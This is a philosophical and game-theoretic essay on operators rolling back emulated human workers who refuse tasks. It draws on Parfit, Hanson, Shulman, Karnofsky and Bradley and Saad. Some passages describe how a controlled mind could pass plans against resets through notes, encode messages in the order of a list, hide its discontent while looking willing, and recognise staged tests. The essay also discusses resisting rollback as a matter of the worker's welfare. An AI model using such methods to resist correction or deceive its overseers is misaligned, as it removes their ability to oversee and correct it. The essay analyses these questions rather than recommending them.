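Unlike an ordinary computer process, an emulated worker that expected to lose its memory in a rollback could plan for it by deciding what to write down and where to leave it. Elnozahy and colleagues assume that a failing process stops, and they do not cover failures in which it keeps running and behaves arbitrarily.

One of the proposals for hourly resets would allow this on purpose. The operator would emulate an exceptionally able and ethical scientist, something like Einstein and Gandhi in one person. The emulation would run extremely fast and have the task of making the world safe. Each run could do little in the hour before its reset, so it could leave information for the next run, in a form as simple as a book or a library.

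People who discussed the proposal raised two objections to the notes. One was that they could carry a plan against the resets from one run to the next. The emulation is supposed to be clever enough to change the world, so it might well be clever enough to end its own resets if it came to dislike them. If one run begins to mind after fifty minutes and writes down why, the reset erases the objection from its mind, but the next run can read the reasons in its first five minutes and has fifty-five left to build on them. Even if no run ever has time to act, each can add to the plan.

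Defenders of the proposal answered that one should choose somebody who accepts the resets and would keep accepting them for at least an hour. Restoring the snapshot brings back that willingness every time, but the willingness was based on the facts as they stood at the start. The thousandth run reads a book about what 999 earlier runs tried and lost, and no hour-long test of the original person could show how they would respond to that.

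The operator could read the notes before the next run does. Shulman would keep his emulated inspectors' messages short and public so that they couldn't contain codes. Short messages make it harder to hide a plan, but not impossible. Ten claims can be listed in about 3.6 million different orders, so the order of an innocent-looking list could encode any one of 3.6 million messages. The next run would have to think of looking at the order and guess the code, but it would be more likely to succeed than a stranger because it is the same person with the same habits and private memories. Tighter limits also make the notes less useful for the work, which was the reason for allowing them.

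The other objection is that reading the notes uses up the hour. At 250 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, a run can read 15,000 words in an hour. Suppose every run reads all the notes and adds 300 words. The second run spends 1.2 minutes reading, the third 2.4, and the fifty-first its entire hour. Even if writing took no time, the runs up to that point would have done about 25 hours of work in total.

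The scientist could keep the book to a fixed length by rewriting it as a summary each hour. At 2,500 words it would take ten minutes to read, but every run would have to cut as much as it added. A library that each run searched would hold more, as long as the run knew what to look for. Some people who discussed the proposal suggested a group of scholars who reset together. This would give a lone researcher people to argue with, and the notes would have more authors.

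### Resetting the surroundings too

Messages, colleagues' memories and files cause trouble after a rollback because the operator restores only the worker. The most complete fix would be to restore the worker's surroundings too. Emulated colleagues, mailboxes, calendars and any virtual office are all data that the operator can save and restore.

Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes rolling back whole communities of "digital people", by which he mostly means emulations living in virtual environments. Whoever sets up the environment could program it to return everything, people included, to an earlier state if certain things change, such as who holds power or which religion is dominant. In his example, a community of digital people forms its own government, which turns authoritarian and repeals their basic rights. Its head then reprograms the environment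 so that if his rule is about to end, the software blocks the action or resets the community. Karnofsky finds the idea disturbing, but adds that it could also be used for good, for instance to make sure that no dictator ever gained power.

Resetting everyone and their surroundings to the same saved moment leaves no inconsistencies within the community. The four colleagues don't remember Ruth's lunch, no email mentions it, and her file holds no assessment from a day she can't recall.

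The software must first detect the change. It can easily check who holds office but not who has private doubts, so a community could be reset a hundred times over its elections while the same discontent grew back in between. If any refusal triggered a reset, resets would be very frequent. An aggrieved worker of the kind described earlier refuses after 89 days on average. In a group of five such workers, refusing independently, the first refusal comes after about 40 days on average. With fifty workers it comes after 12 or 13 days, and with a thousand after less than three. A town of a thousand that went back to day 0 at every refusal would rarely complete its first working week. The operator would do better to wait until many workers had refused, but each reset would then erase more of everyone's work.

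Rolling back the whole community would also erase the work of people who had not refused anything. Friendships, inventions and half-written books would be lost, along with anything the community had learned from its own mistakes. To keep any of this, the operator would have to copy it out before the reset and back in afterward, and whatever it copied could contain a message.

Karnofsky also points out that outsiders could still destroy, hack or alter the server. He thinks this protection might fail only if, after a long period of growth and settlement in space, the server were light years from anyone interested in doing so. A court could easily reach an insurance firm's server.

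The method also suits the firm badly for a more ordinary reason. Karnofsky's ruler wants to stay in power and needs little from outside except electricity, whereas the firm wants its office to answer claimants, who don't reset. After a reset, a claimant who phoned to ask when her payment would arrive could reach an assessor who had never heard of her and was about to turn down the same claim. To prevent that, the firm would need staff outside the reset to keep track of everything the office had sent out, and they would see more of the rejected claims than Ruth did.

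## Whether the threat of rollback deters resistance or hides it

An operator loses something each time it rolls back a worker, but would lose almost nothing if the threat of rollback kept workers from refusing at all, because it only has to carry out the threat when the threat fails. No experiment shows whether such a threat would work on emulations. The evidence comes from research on punishing people, game theory about players who forget, and arithmetic with invented numbers.

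### What punishment does to someone who forgets it

Lumen Learning's criminal law course distinguishes several purposes of punishment. Specific deterrence discourages the offender from committing another crime for fear of a similar or worse penalty. General deterrence discourages other people who hear about the penalty. Incapacitation only stops the offender from acting, as prison stops a burglar from breaking into houses while he is locked up.

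When the operator restores Ruth to day 0, it incapacitates the mind that refused, which never acts again unless the operator stored it and runs it. But a completed rollback cannot produce specific deterrence:

1. A past penalty deters someone only if they remember it or hold a belief that they formed because of it.
2. Rollback returns every memory and belief to its state at the snapshot, which the operator saved before the penalty.
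3. So the restored worker is exactly as afraid of refusing as it was on day 0.

Older methods of breaking resistance relied on memory. Bet On It's *Robin's Turing Test* mentions that slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers", whose treatment would not have worked on someone who forgot it. To keep Ruth frightened, an operator would have to punish her and then either leave her running or save a new snapshot. A reader of Hanson's post on slavery suggested a cheaper method: raise one emulation in an extremely punishing environment, copy it, and only pretend that the copies face the same treatment. Every rollback would then restore the fear too. The reader doubted that this would be profitable, because if emulations earned only 0.1 per cent more than their upkeep, an equally small drop in output would wipe out the gain.

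Operators may not lose much by giving up specific deterrence, since it seems weak even in people who remember their punishment. *Deterrence*, a chapter on criminal justice reform, gives sound reasons to suspect that being punished increases later offending. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* concludes that more severe punishments do not "chasten" convicted people and that prison may increase reoffending.

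A rollback can still deter other workers, because Omar and Lena remember what happened to Ruth and might keep quiet. But they also remember why she refused, so her example spreads her grievance as well as the warning.

### Telling the worker in advance

The threat can deter Ruth herself only if she knows about it before she refuses. Either the snapshot already includes that knowledge, or somebody has to tell her again after each restoration.

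The operator can easily put the threat in the snapshot by explaining the policy to the worker on day 0 and then saving her. Every later run knows the threat, but no run remembers the operator carrying it out. This could matter a lot, because the research company NSI (2024) reports that the likelihood of punishment appears to shape people's behaviour most, followed by its speed and then its severity. A rollback is about as fast as a punishment can be, but the worker has only the operator's word for how likely it is.

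The operator can seemingly make the threat credible by telling Ruth after each restoration that she refused on day 89 and that it restored her. But if the earlier Ruth also knew about the threat, the restored Ruth learns that it failed to deter her. The earlier Ruth had the same temperament and three more months of knowledge, and she decided to refuse anyway. If the restored Ruth trusts her own judgement, she could well take that as a reason to look harder at the files.

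She also cannot check the story from memory. An operator could tell a worker on her first run that it had already restored her ninety-nine times, or tell a worker on her hundredth run that it had never restored anyone. Hanson expects emulations to want reliable records of their copy history. Letting outsiders keep such records would make an operator's threats more believable but prevent it from bluffing.

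### How much the worker stands to lose

How strongly the threat affects a worker depends on how many days rollback would erase and on whether the worker sees losing them as forgetting or as dying. The worker's view of the loss also bears on whether rollback wrongs it.

Suppose Ruth thinks refusing is worth losing 30 days of memory, and expects the operator to restore her to day 0 with probability *q* if she refuses. If she regards rollback as forgetting, the threat stops her on day *t* only when *q* × *t* is more than 30. If rollback is certain, the threat begins to work after day 30. If she thinks the operator will notice and act only half the time, it begins to work after day 60. So the threat is weakest against new workers, who have the least memory to lose. That suits an operator whose workers build up grievances slowly, but the threat is useless against the worker described earlier that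 is most likely to refuse on its first day.

If Ruth regards rollback as dying, she would lose the rest of her life rather than the days since the snapshot. With ten years, or 3,650 days, ahead of her, even a 1 per cent chance of rollback is an expected loss of 36.5 days, which outweighs the 30 days. Going back five minutes would frighten her as much as going back 89 days. A worker that was unsure might still be afraid. If it thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that rollback is death, its expected loss from being rolled back would be 365 days, far more than the 89 days of memory.

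Frequent scheduled resets undermine the threat on either view. A worker that goes back to day 0 every ten days never has more than ten days to lose. If it refuses on the last afternoon, it loses only a few hours, because the operator was going to restore it that evening anyway. A spur in its final hour has as little to lose, unless the operator has promised it retirement and can withdraw that promise.

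None of this applies to a worker that would accept any loss on principle, but rollback may still discourage such a worker by making refusal seem futile. Ruth refuses because she wants the firm to pay the claimants. If she knows that a fresh copy of her will be rejecting their claims the next morning, she may carry on out of hopelessness rather than fear.

### The first run and the hundredth

A restored worker cannot remember whether this is its first run or its hundredth. Game theorists call this absentmindedness. Their standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to take the second highway exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth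 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

He can't plan to leave at the second exit, because any plan has to treat both exits alike. If he always leaves, he gets 0, and if he always drives on, he gets 1. He does better by leaving it to chance. If he drives on with probability *p* at each exit, his expected payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

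This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein found it puzzling that the driver can want to abandon his plan once he is on the road, although he has learned nothing new. Suppose he plans always to drive on, which is worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he reckons that it is equally likely to be either one, so leaving now is worth half of 4, or 2. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that planning and acting involve different considerations but that there is no inconsistency. As Wittbrodt (2025) explains their view in *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, the driver at one exit can't also choose for the other, so he should take his conduct there as given.

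On that view, the driver gains nothing by abandoning the best plan once he is on the road. If he follows it, 60 per cent of the exits he reaches will be first exits. Leaving is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth 1 if he is at the second exit and 2 on average if he is at the first, because his plan then gives him a one-in-three chance of getting home. Driving on is therefore worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6, the same as leaving.

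Ruth's runs resemble the exits. The plan she carries in the snapshot has to serve every run that looks the same to her, though it can leave some choices to chance. She can also estimate how often the operator has restored her. If she refuses in a share *r* of her runs, and the operator restores her until she completes a run without refusing, then a share 1 − *r* of her runs are first runs. A worker that knows it would refuse nine times in ten should conclude, when it wakes on day 0, that it has probably been restored before.

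The comparison is imperfect because Piccione and Rubinstein's driver has no outside memory aids, whereas Ruth has colleagues, a calendar and a file of old assessments. The operator would have to control all of these to keep her as forgetful as the driver.

### Refusing in every run

If every run faces the same choice, Ruth might do better by adopting a policy of refusing in all of them than by deciding each time whether a single refusal is worthwhile. Suppose the firm will start paying valid claims once she has refused in three runs in a row. She values that outcome at 10 and each lost run at −1. Refusing in every run therefore gives her 10 − 3 = 7, compared with 0 if she never refuses.

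A single run that takes the others' choices as given may reach a different answer. If the others would comply, refusing alone loses 1 and achieves nothing. If the others would refuse, complying loses the whole gain. Both policies are therefore stable, even though one is much better for her. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the best overall plan from a plan that a player cannot improve by deviating in one instance. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), the player likewise treats her choices elsewhere as beyond her influence. Deviating in one instance never improves the best overall plan, but the same can be true of worse plans.

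Half-hearted refusal is worse than none. If Ruth refuses with probability *p* in each run, her expected payoff is

10*p*³ − (*p* + *p*² + *p*³) = 9*p*³ − *p*² − *p*,

which is negative unless *p* is above about 0.39. A run that expects the others to refuse less than 23 per cent of the time does better by complying. Ruth might object that the other runs are not strangers. They have the same mind and much the same evidence, so whatever reasoning persuades her probably persuades them. Whether that entitles her to choose as if for all of them is a matter of dispute in decision theory. She can avoid the dispute by settling on the policy before the operator takes the snapshot.

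Wittbrodt shows how forgetting could give her bargaining power. In his model, a proposer makes an offer in each of a fixed number of rounds, either on its own terms or on the responder's, and both get nothing if they have not agreed by the deadline. A responder who knows that it is the last round accepts any offer, so the proposer never has to concede. But a responder who can't tell the rounds apart may refuse even at the deadline, and a proposer who knows this has a reason to concede. Wittbrodt proves that such a responder, which he compares to a union committee with a standing mandate, behaves like one that fixes a single rule in advance.

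Suppose the firm needs an assessor in place by a certain date and each run is a round of the game. The firm earns 100 if Ruth works on its terms and 60 if it pays the valid claims. In one of Wittbrodt's equilibria, which exists if both sides are patient enough, the responder accepts the bad terms with a probability equal to the ratio of the lower payoff to the higher, so Ruth would comply in 60 per cent of runs and refuse in the rest. The firm would insist on its own terms in every round before the last, and sometimes concede in the last.

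That advantage is real but not dependable. In another equilibrium of the same game, the responder accepts the proposer's terms at once, and the theory does not determine which equilibrium the two sides will reach. The advantage can also vanish if the proposer can make small concessions. Wittbrodt analyses a two-round version in which the proposer can offer any share of the gains and its offers don't depend on what happened before. If the players are at all impatient, the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts immediately. A firm that could pay a few more of the disputed claims each time would probably have less to fear from Ruth than one that had to choose between two fixed policies.

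Whether Ruth's policy makes rollback unprofitable depends on how early in each run she refuses. If she stops on about day 89 every time, the operator still gets 78 per cent of full output before losses from the refusals. That is enough for a profit unless hardware costs more than 78 per cent of the value of a skilled worker's output. If she stops on day 10 and each refusal loses another five days of work, the operator gets only 17 per cent, which would not cover the hardware even at the top of Hanson's range, where wages are four times the cost of hardware. But by day 10 she has hardly read enough files to know that anything is wrong.

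She could get around this by resolving, before the snapshot, to stop work whenever she finds good evidence that the operator has rolled her back for refusing. She would then refuse on the first morning that anyone told her about day 89, so the operator could no longer use past rollbacks as a warning and would have to hide them, along with everything in the office that might reveal them. This policy fails if the operator has an older snapshot from before she adopted it, and a rival firm could exploit it by forging evidence of a rollback.

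The firm's best reply is to replace Ruth. Training an emulation of someone else costs less than two rollbacks to day 0, so Ruth's policy can cost the firm at most roughly the price of one replacement. That price is close to zero if the firm already has a trained snapshot of another assessor. The firm could also choose someone more docile. Ruth's policy can force the firm to change only if the likely replacements would refuse too, so refusals by Omar and Lena might help, but refusals by fifty copies of Ruth would not. If she only wants to take no part in cheating claimants, being replaced gives her that.

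### Quiet workers who are not content

Suppose the operator starts 100 runs from one snapshot. Fifty workers refuse openly, ten hide their objections and keep working, and forty work willingly. The operator restores the fifty refusers and reruns them, repeating this until nobody refuses. The table gives the average result if every rerun has the same odds as the first run.

| Stage | Refusing openly | Hiding discontent | Working willingly |
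|---|---|---|---|
| After the first 100 runs | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Refusers rerun once | 25 | 15 | 60 |
| Refusers rerun twice | 12.5 | 17.5 | 70 |
| Refusers rerun until none refuses | 0 | 20 | 80 |

Rerunning the fifty workers who refused until none of them refuses takes about 100 reruns, and it raises the number of workers hiding their discontent from ten to 20. The increase comes from selection, not learning. Each run starts with no memory of the others and has the same one-in-ten chance of hiding as before, but the operator discards the runs that object openly and keeps the ones that object silently. Ten of the 50 workers who did not refuse were hiding from the beginning, and rollback replaces the other fifty with workers in the same proportion.

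Adding a threat makes the concealment worse. Suppose the worker already knew about rollback when the snapshot was taken, so every run knows about it, and this frightens 20 of the 50 open refusers into hiding their objections. The first 100 runs now contain 30 who refuse, 30 who hide their objections and 40 who are willing. If the operator reruns the refusers until none is left, about 43 in 100 of the resulting workers (30/70) will be hiding objections. The operator would see fewer refusals and need fewer reruns, and could easily conclude that morale had improved.

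The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference one does not privately hold because of social pressure. He used the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised almost everybody. Many people privately opposed their governments but would speak out only if enough others did, so a small protest could set off a much larger one. The 20 workers whom the threat frightened into silence fit his account. The ten who would have hidden anyway are not responding to rollback, although they also make consent look more common than it is.

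Kuran's account also suggests how the silence might end. People in a country differ in how many others must speak out before they will, so a protest can stall when it reaches the more cautious ones. The hidden objectors all come from one snapshot, so they probably need about the same number of others to speak out first. A small protest might move none of them, and a slightly larger one might move nearly all of them within a few subjective hours.

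Selection becomes more dangerous if the operator saves a successful run and uses it as the starting point for the next group of workers. Shulman imagines something like this for training, where the best performers become the template for the next generation. If an operator picked one of the quiet workers in the first table at random, it would have a one-in-five chance of choosing one that already objected in secret. Every copy of that worker would start with the objection, and rolling back to the new snapshot could not remove it.

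An operator could use Shulman's staged tests to look for concealment, but a worker that recognizes a test can behave differently during it. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate this weakness with Volkswagen, which was found in 2015 to have installed software in some diesel cars that detected emissions tests. A staged test reveals intentions only if the worker can't tell it from reality and doesn't remember earlier tests. Rollback erases those memories, but making the test convincing is harder. Hanson expects emulations in unusual situations to suspect a simulation and behave especially loyally. A worker that finds an unexpected chance to expose the firm might therefore take it for a test and do nothing. This protects the operator while the worker is unsure, but it makes a loyal result nearly worthless as evidence.

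Hanson mentions another possible method, in which emulations could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. The best match for one of Ruth's copies would be another copy of Ruth. But that inspector would have Ruth's values, so if it found out what the others had seen in the files, it might come to share their objection and hide it from the operator too.

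## Whether rolling back a worker wrongs it

Even if an operator can easily undo a worker's refusal by rolling it back, doing so may be wrong. That depends on what the worker loses, whether it agreed to the loss, and whether anyone can wrong an emulation at all. No experiment can settle these questions, so the evidence is philosophical argument, which two human cases help to check: sleeping pills that erase part of an evening, and people who sign medical instructions before dementia sets in.

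### Forgetting an evening or ending a life

Shulman compared replacing an emulation with last night's copy to forgetting an evening of drinking, citing Hanson for the comparison and relying on the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of survival. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that what matters when we care about our own future is a relation he called R, which combines psychological connectedness and psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait, and it comes in degrees. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of such links. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of being ten, but she remembers being seventy, when she remembered being sixty, and so on back to ten.

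The Ruth who refuses on day 89 and the restored Ruth are each continuous with day-0 Ruth, but not with each other. Parfit pointed out that if people reproduced by splitting in two, two descendants of the same ancestor could stand in this relation. Shulman mentions a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that she dies. But that question concerns a person's successor, as Shulman notes, and the restored Ruth is more like a sister of the Ruth who refused.

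Parfit had experienced something similar with sleeping pills that left him awake for an hour and then erased his memory of the second half. He called that half-hour a psychological branch line, because it was connected to his past but not to his future. If he solved a practical problem then, he would have to leave himself a letter about it, as he would for somebody else, and he once found such a letter under his razor.

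In Parfit's harder case, a machine builds an exact replica of him on Mars but damages his heart, so that he will die on Earth within days while the replica lives on. The replica is continuous with him as he was that morning, before the scan. Parfit concluded that dying while the replica lives on is about as good as surviving, though he admitted that his view is hard to believe here. In a passage quoted in *Persons in Prospect*, the replica tries to console him, without much success, and promises to care for his children and finish his book.

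Ruth on day 89 could not count on a promise like that. Parfit's replica can finish his book because it shares his intentions, but the restored Ruth lacks the intention that the refusing Ruth most wants someone to carry out.

The opposing view is that the refusing Ruth was a person in her own right and the operator destroyed her. Bradley and Saad describe the development of Emma, their fictional emulation, the same way. They allow that a person may survive having her memory erased, but hold that deleting a whole copy leaves nothing of the person behind.

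In software, erasing a worker's memories is hard to distinguish from deleting the worker. An operator could in principle reverse the 89 days of changes one by one in the running emulation until the network was exactly as it had been on day 0, which sounds like severe amnesia. Or the operator could stop the emulation and load the day-0 file. The resulting minds would be identical. Anyone who thinks Ruth survives the first method but dies in the second must hold that the method matters, whereas Parfit held that Relation R matters whatever its cause.

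Parfit also discusses a view he attributes to Thomas Nagel, that a person is essentially a particular brain. For an emulation, the nearest equivalent to a brain is the machine that runs it. If Ruth is that machine, she would survive any rollback on the same computer and die whenever the operator moved her to another, even if she noticed nothing and lost no memories. That is a strange result, and defenders of the brain view would probably deny that their view applies to software.

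### One hour, one month and twenty years

The views differ in how much they care about the length of the rollback.

| Time since the snapshot | If psychological connection matters | If each run is a separate person | If the machine matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | About as good as survival | Death after an hour of life | Survival |
| One month | Survival with a gap, usually | Death after a month of life | Survival with a gap |
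| Twenty years | Far worse than survival, better than death | Death after twenty years of life | Survival with severe amnesia |

The comparison with forgetting is easiest to defend when the rollback erases only an hour. Parfit thought that a separation of ten minutes or ten seconds could make no real difference, and an hour is not much longer. The separate-person view has trouble specifying when a run becomes somebody new. If this happens at once, stopping an emulation one second after starting it from a snapshot kills someone. If it takes a day or a week, the line looks arbitrary. Nagel defined a "day-person", for whom any break in consciousness, including sleep, is death. Parfit accepted that such beings exist in a sense, but thought their boundaries were unimportant. The boundaries of a one-hour run may be unimportant too.

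Losing a month would leave nearly all of Ruth's memories and character intact, since a month is about 0.2 per cent of the life of somebody whose brain was scanned at 35. But the length of the deleted period can mislead. Parfit held that the value of a future self depends both on how closely we are connected to it and on whether we value its features. He would welcome hypnosis that removed his laziness, his fear of flying and the memories of a wretched life. If only two things gave his life meaning, he would regard a change that removed both as nearly as bad as death. So deleting a month spent learning software is a nuisance, but deleting the month in which an emulation fell in love might be more than a nuisance. The insurance case falls in between, because Ruth keeps her unwillingness to cheat people but loses the knowledge that she has been helping to do it.

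Losing twenty years to a rollback is not like forgetting an evening, even on Parfit's own view. He considered a replica who had lived separately for forty years and judged that dying while this replica lived on would be better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as surviving. Rollback is somewhat milder, because the restored mind has not lived a separate life in the meantime. Still, a worker scanned at 35 and now 55 in subjective years would lose more than a third of her life, including any convictions and attachments she had formed since the scan. At the speed Hanson expects, twenty subjective years take about a week of clock time, so the operator could erase them by restoring last week's backup.

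Parfit's view fits these three cases better than its rivals because it lets the loss grow with what has happened since the snapshot, but it has trouble with repeated rollbacks. If an operator resets a worker every hour for twenty years, it carries out about 175,000 rollbacks, each of which the view treats as no worse than forgetting an hour. The worker never reaches 55, so the operator never destroys a 55-year-old. Yet somebody has worked for twenty years and kept nothing from it, not even a memory. If that is a wrong, it lies in preventing the worker from accumulating those years of life, since no single reset ended more than an hour of it.

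### Forgetting by choice

The man who drinks too much chose to drink, and Parfit chose to take his pills. If an employer slipped such a pill into a worker's coffee so that she would forget why she had just refused an order, most people would say he had wronged her badly, even though she had lost only half an hour of memory and nobody had died. So the comparison with forgetting may show that the loss is smaller, but it doesn't excuse the person who imposes it.

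The operator would naturally reply that Ruth did choose, because on day 0 she signed a clause allowing the operator to restore her if she ever refused to work.

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) describes a case about whether such an arrangement can hold. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his later self. In middle age he does ask. Parfit thought she might reasonably feel bound to refuse, because the young man to whom she made the promise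 is no longer there to release her from it.

Ruth's ideals did not fade as the Russian's did, so the story does not support an operator that claims to be keeping faith with day-0 Ruth against a later self who has changed. On day 0 she was already unwilling to cheat claimants, and on day 89, once she knew the facts, she acted on that unwillingness. The middle-aged Russian is more like a Ruth who has grown used to rejecting good claims. If day-0 Ruth had asked Omar to restore her if she ever stopped minding, rolling back that later Ruth would protect her ideals, and Omar would be in much the same position as the Russian's wife.

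The wife's promise is also a poor model for Ruth's, because the wife made hers to her husband, whereas Ruth's promise to the operator has to bind her own later self. Parfit thought we can promise to help somebody and all their later selves, since we can clearly promise to help other people. It is less clear that we can bind our own later selves, because a person can arguably commit only herself. He thought the commitment might be weaker when the psychological connections between the two selves are weaker.

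This argument helps Ruth little over 89 days, because she is obviously still much the same woman who signed, but it helps her a lot over twenty years. The clause is therefore weakest when the rollback erases the most. An operator that restores a worker to her state of twenty years ago has to claim either that she is the same self who signed, and so it is taking twenty years from her, or that she is a different self, and so she never signed.

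### Permission and promise

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit observes that most of us think a person of sound mind can always waive any commitment made to her. He compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat. In the same way, if the clause is Ruth's permission to restore her, her refusal on day 89 withdraws it, even if the clause tells the operator to ignore later refusals.

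If the clause is a promise that Ruth made in exchange for the job, she cannot cancel it on her own. Then the question is whether she made it on fair terms.

Parfit allows exceptions when something clouds a person's judgement, such as addiction, extreme stress, or the Sirens' song that Odysseus heard while tied to the mast. We may keep cigarettes from a friend who begs for them after making us promise to refuse. An operator might argue that Ruth was exhausted on day 89, or that a colleague had spent weeks manipulating her, and in some cases the operator would be right. But reading insurance files for three months is a normal way to form a belief about them. The operator cannot treat that belief as a sign of clouded judgement just because it is inconvenient.

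### What the signer did not know

Doctors and lawyers face a real version of this problem with advance directives, which are people's instructions for their treatment if they later lose the capacity to decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who by all accounts was very happy. He thought that if she had signed a document years earlier refusing treatment for any serious illness she developed after becoming demented, doctors should follow it. He distinguished people's interest in having pleasant experiences from their interest in living a life that makes sense by their own convictions, and held that only the competent Margo could judge what the second interest required.

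Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people have no such plan for their lives as a whole and take things as they come. People who sign directives also know little about what dementia will be like for them, and by the time they could find out, they can no longer revise the directives. She thought doctors and the law should give more weight to the patient's present interests.

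Neither position supports the operator. Dworkin gives the earlier self authority because the later one can no longer make decisions that express her own convictions. Ruth can still make such decisions, and on his view a competent person who changes her mind replaces her earlier instructions. Dresser distrusts the earlier self because she knew too little, and day-0 Ruth had not read a single file. Ruth has gained knowledge and abilities since then, whereas Margo lost them to dementia, so Ruth has a better claim to be heard on either account.

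How much the missing knowledge matters depends on whether the firm had it. If the firm knew that it was rejecting good claims and kept quiet, it obtained her signature by concealment, and the promise does not bind her. If nobody at the firm knew, the firm is less to blame, but it is still holding her to terms that she would probably have rejected had she known the facts. An honest firm could write the possibility into the clause: "you may find that we refuse claims we ought to pay, and if you object, we will restore you." The operator would have a much better argument for restoring a worker who had signed that. But she would also have agreed to keep harming claimants without knowing it, and a worker cannot waive the claimants' rights.

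Some agreements to be rolled back would still bind a worker who has since learned more. An emulated inspector might agree to return to a saved state after each visit to a rival country, as Shulman proposes, knowing that she would learn its secrets. Learning them gives her no new reason to object, because her agreement already covered that. Ruth, however, discovered something her agreement did not cover.

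### Asking until somebody signs

All of this assumes that day-0 Ruth could have refused to sign. An emulation that the operator can stop at will cannot easily decline anything. Rollback makes this worse, because the operator can undo a refusal to sign just as it can undo a refusal to work. Suppose Ruth would sign in one run out of twenty, depending on her mood and how the manager phrased the request. After 45 attempts, the operator would have about a 90 per cent chance of having her signature. If each conversation lasts ten subjective minutes, all 45 would take 27 seconds at Hanson's speed. The Ruth who signs would remember only one conversation, in which nobody pressed her.

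Her signature is sincere, but an outsider can learn almost nothing from it about what she would agree to if her answer counted. For her consent to mean something, the operator would have to ask once and accept the answer, or at least publish in how many runs she refused. An agreement the human original made before the scan is better in this respect, because the original could have refused and left the building. But the original will never experience the rollback, and Parfit's doubt about binding anyone except one's present self also applies here.

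Bradley and Saad raise several objections to consent that an operator has engineered by shaping the mind that gives it. The shaping has to begin before there is any consent to it. Consent must also be informed, and Emma's developers deceive her throughout. They add that we rightly demand stronger evidence of consent when a procedure mainly benefits someone else, as when a living person donates a kidney to a stranger. And because Emma's mind keeps changing, her consent at one time doesn't guarantee her consent at another. The first objection applies less to Ruth, whose values came from an ordinary human life, but the others apply to her in full.

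Some philosophers think that a mind that sincerely wants to serve is not wronged by serving. Steve Petersen imagines a machine that produces people whose greatest wish is to serve us, and defends using it. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious instrument that longs to dive into the Sun and send back data. Bradley and Saad answer that Emma's developers cannot simply install such wishes, but have to instil them through a long and harsh process. They also doubt that anyone may create willing servants at all, because the servants may lack self-respect and any chance to examine and change their values. Rollback after every refusal takes away that chance, because the operator keeps the worker willing by restoring her earlier self whenever she changes her mind.

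### The wrongs in Bradley and Saad's argument

Bradley and Saad describe ten ways the people who make an emulation safe could easily wrong it. They rely on ordinary judgements about how we may treat humans, so they do not need a complete moral theory. Four of the ten bear closely on rollback, but Bradley and Saad wrote about a whole programme of training and testing, and applying the charges to restoring one insurance assessor takes some work.

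Destruction is the gravest of the possible wrongs. Common morality allows us to destroy a person in self-defence, and Emma's developers might say that an unsafe mind threatens humanity. Bradley and Saad reply that she poses no immediate threat, so destroying her is like assassinating innocent scientists because they could one day cause a disaster. The developers also created the danger. An operator has even less excuse with Ruth, who has only stopped assessing claims.

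Bradley and Saad count it as brainwashing when Emma's developers delete her belief that humans would be wrong to dominate AI systems. Rollback is a less exact case of brainwashing, because it gives Ruth no new belief and she may reach the same conclusion again. The purpose is still similar, as the operator removes a belief because of what it leads her to do, whether or not the belief is true. If the operator then lets her think that this is her first day, it also deceives her.

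The charge of stunting is that an operator, for its own benefit, holds back a worker's development. Emma's developers reverse any gain in her abilities that exceeds their limit. A worker rolled back to day 0 every ten days can work for 1,000 days and never have more than ten days of growth. Bradley and Saad thought that letting Emma develop freely later would not cancel the wrong.

The last of the four is exploitation. Emma works unpaid, never freely agreed to it and has no power to bargain. Paying her would be better, but they doubt that the pay could be fair when she cannot look for other work, and they compare it to the wages of prisoners and slaves. Ruth's only bargaining power is refusing to work, and rollback takes it away. Rollback also makes it hard to pay her. If the firm puts 89 days' wages into the restored Ruth's account, then on the separate-person view it has paid someone other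 than the person who earned them.

Which of these charges apply depends on whether the restored Ruth is the same person. If she is, the operator has taken away part of her life and held her back. If she is someone else, it has destroyed the Ruth who refused. So the operator cannot escape blame merely by choosing a theory of identity, but the theory greatly affects how much blame it deserves. On Parfit's view, the charge for a single lost hour is modest.

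#### Storing the mind that refused

An operator worried about destroying the day-89 mind could store it before restoring day 0. Bradley and Saad considered such backups for Emma and found that they reduce destruction but lead to the creation of more minds. They object to that creation because a company makes these minds for its own use while foreseeing that it will harm them. Ruth's operator can foresee that harm more clearly with each refusal.

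They also ask when the operator should make a backup, and what guarantees that nobody will eventually destroy it. At Hanson's speed, a worker that refuses about once every 89 subjective days leaves about 4,100 stored minds per clock year. Unless somebody runs them, storing them postpones the question of whether the operator has ended their lives. Running them all in slow retirement would settle that question, and Hanson thinks it would cost little per mind. But each retired Ruth would need a life worth having, and probably an explanation of her situation.

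#### A good life, or a lesser evil

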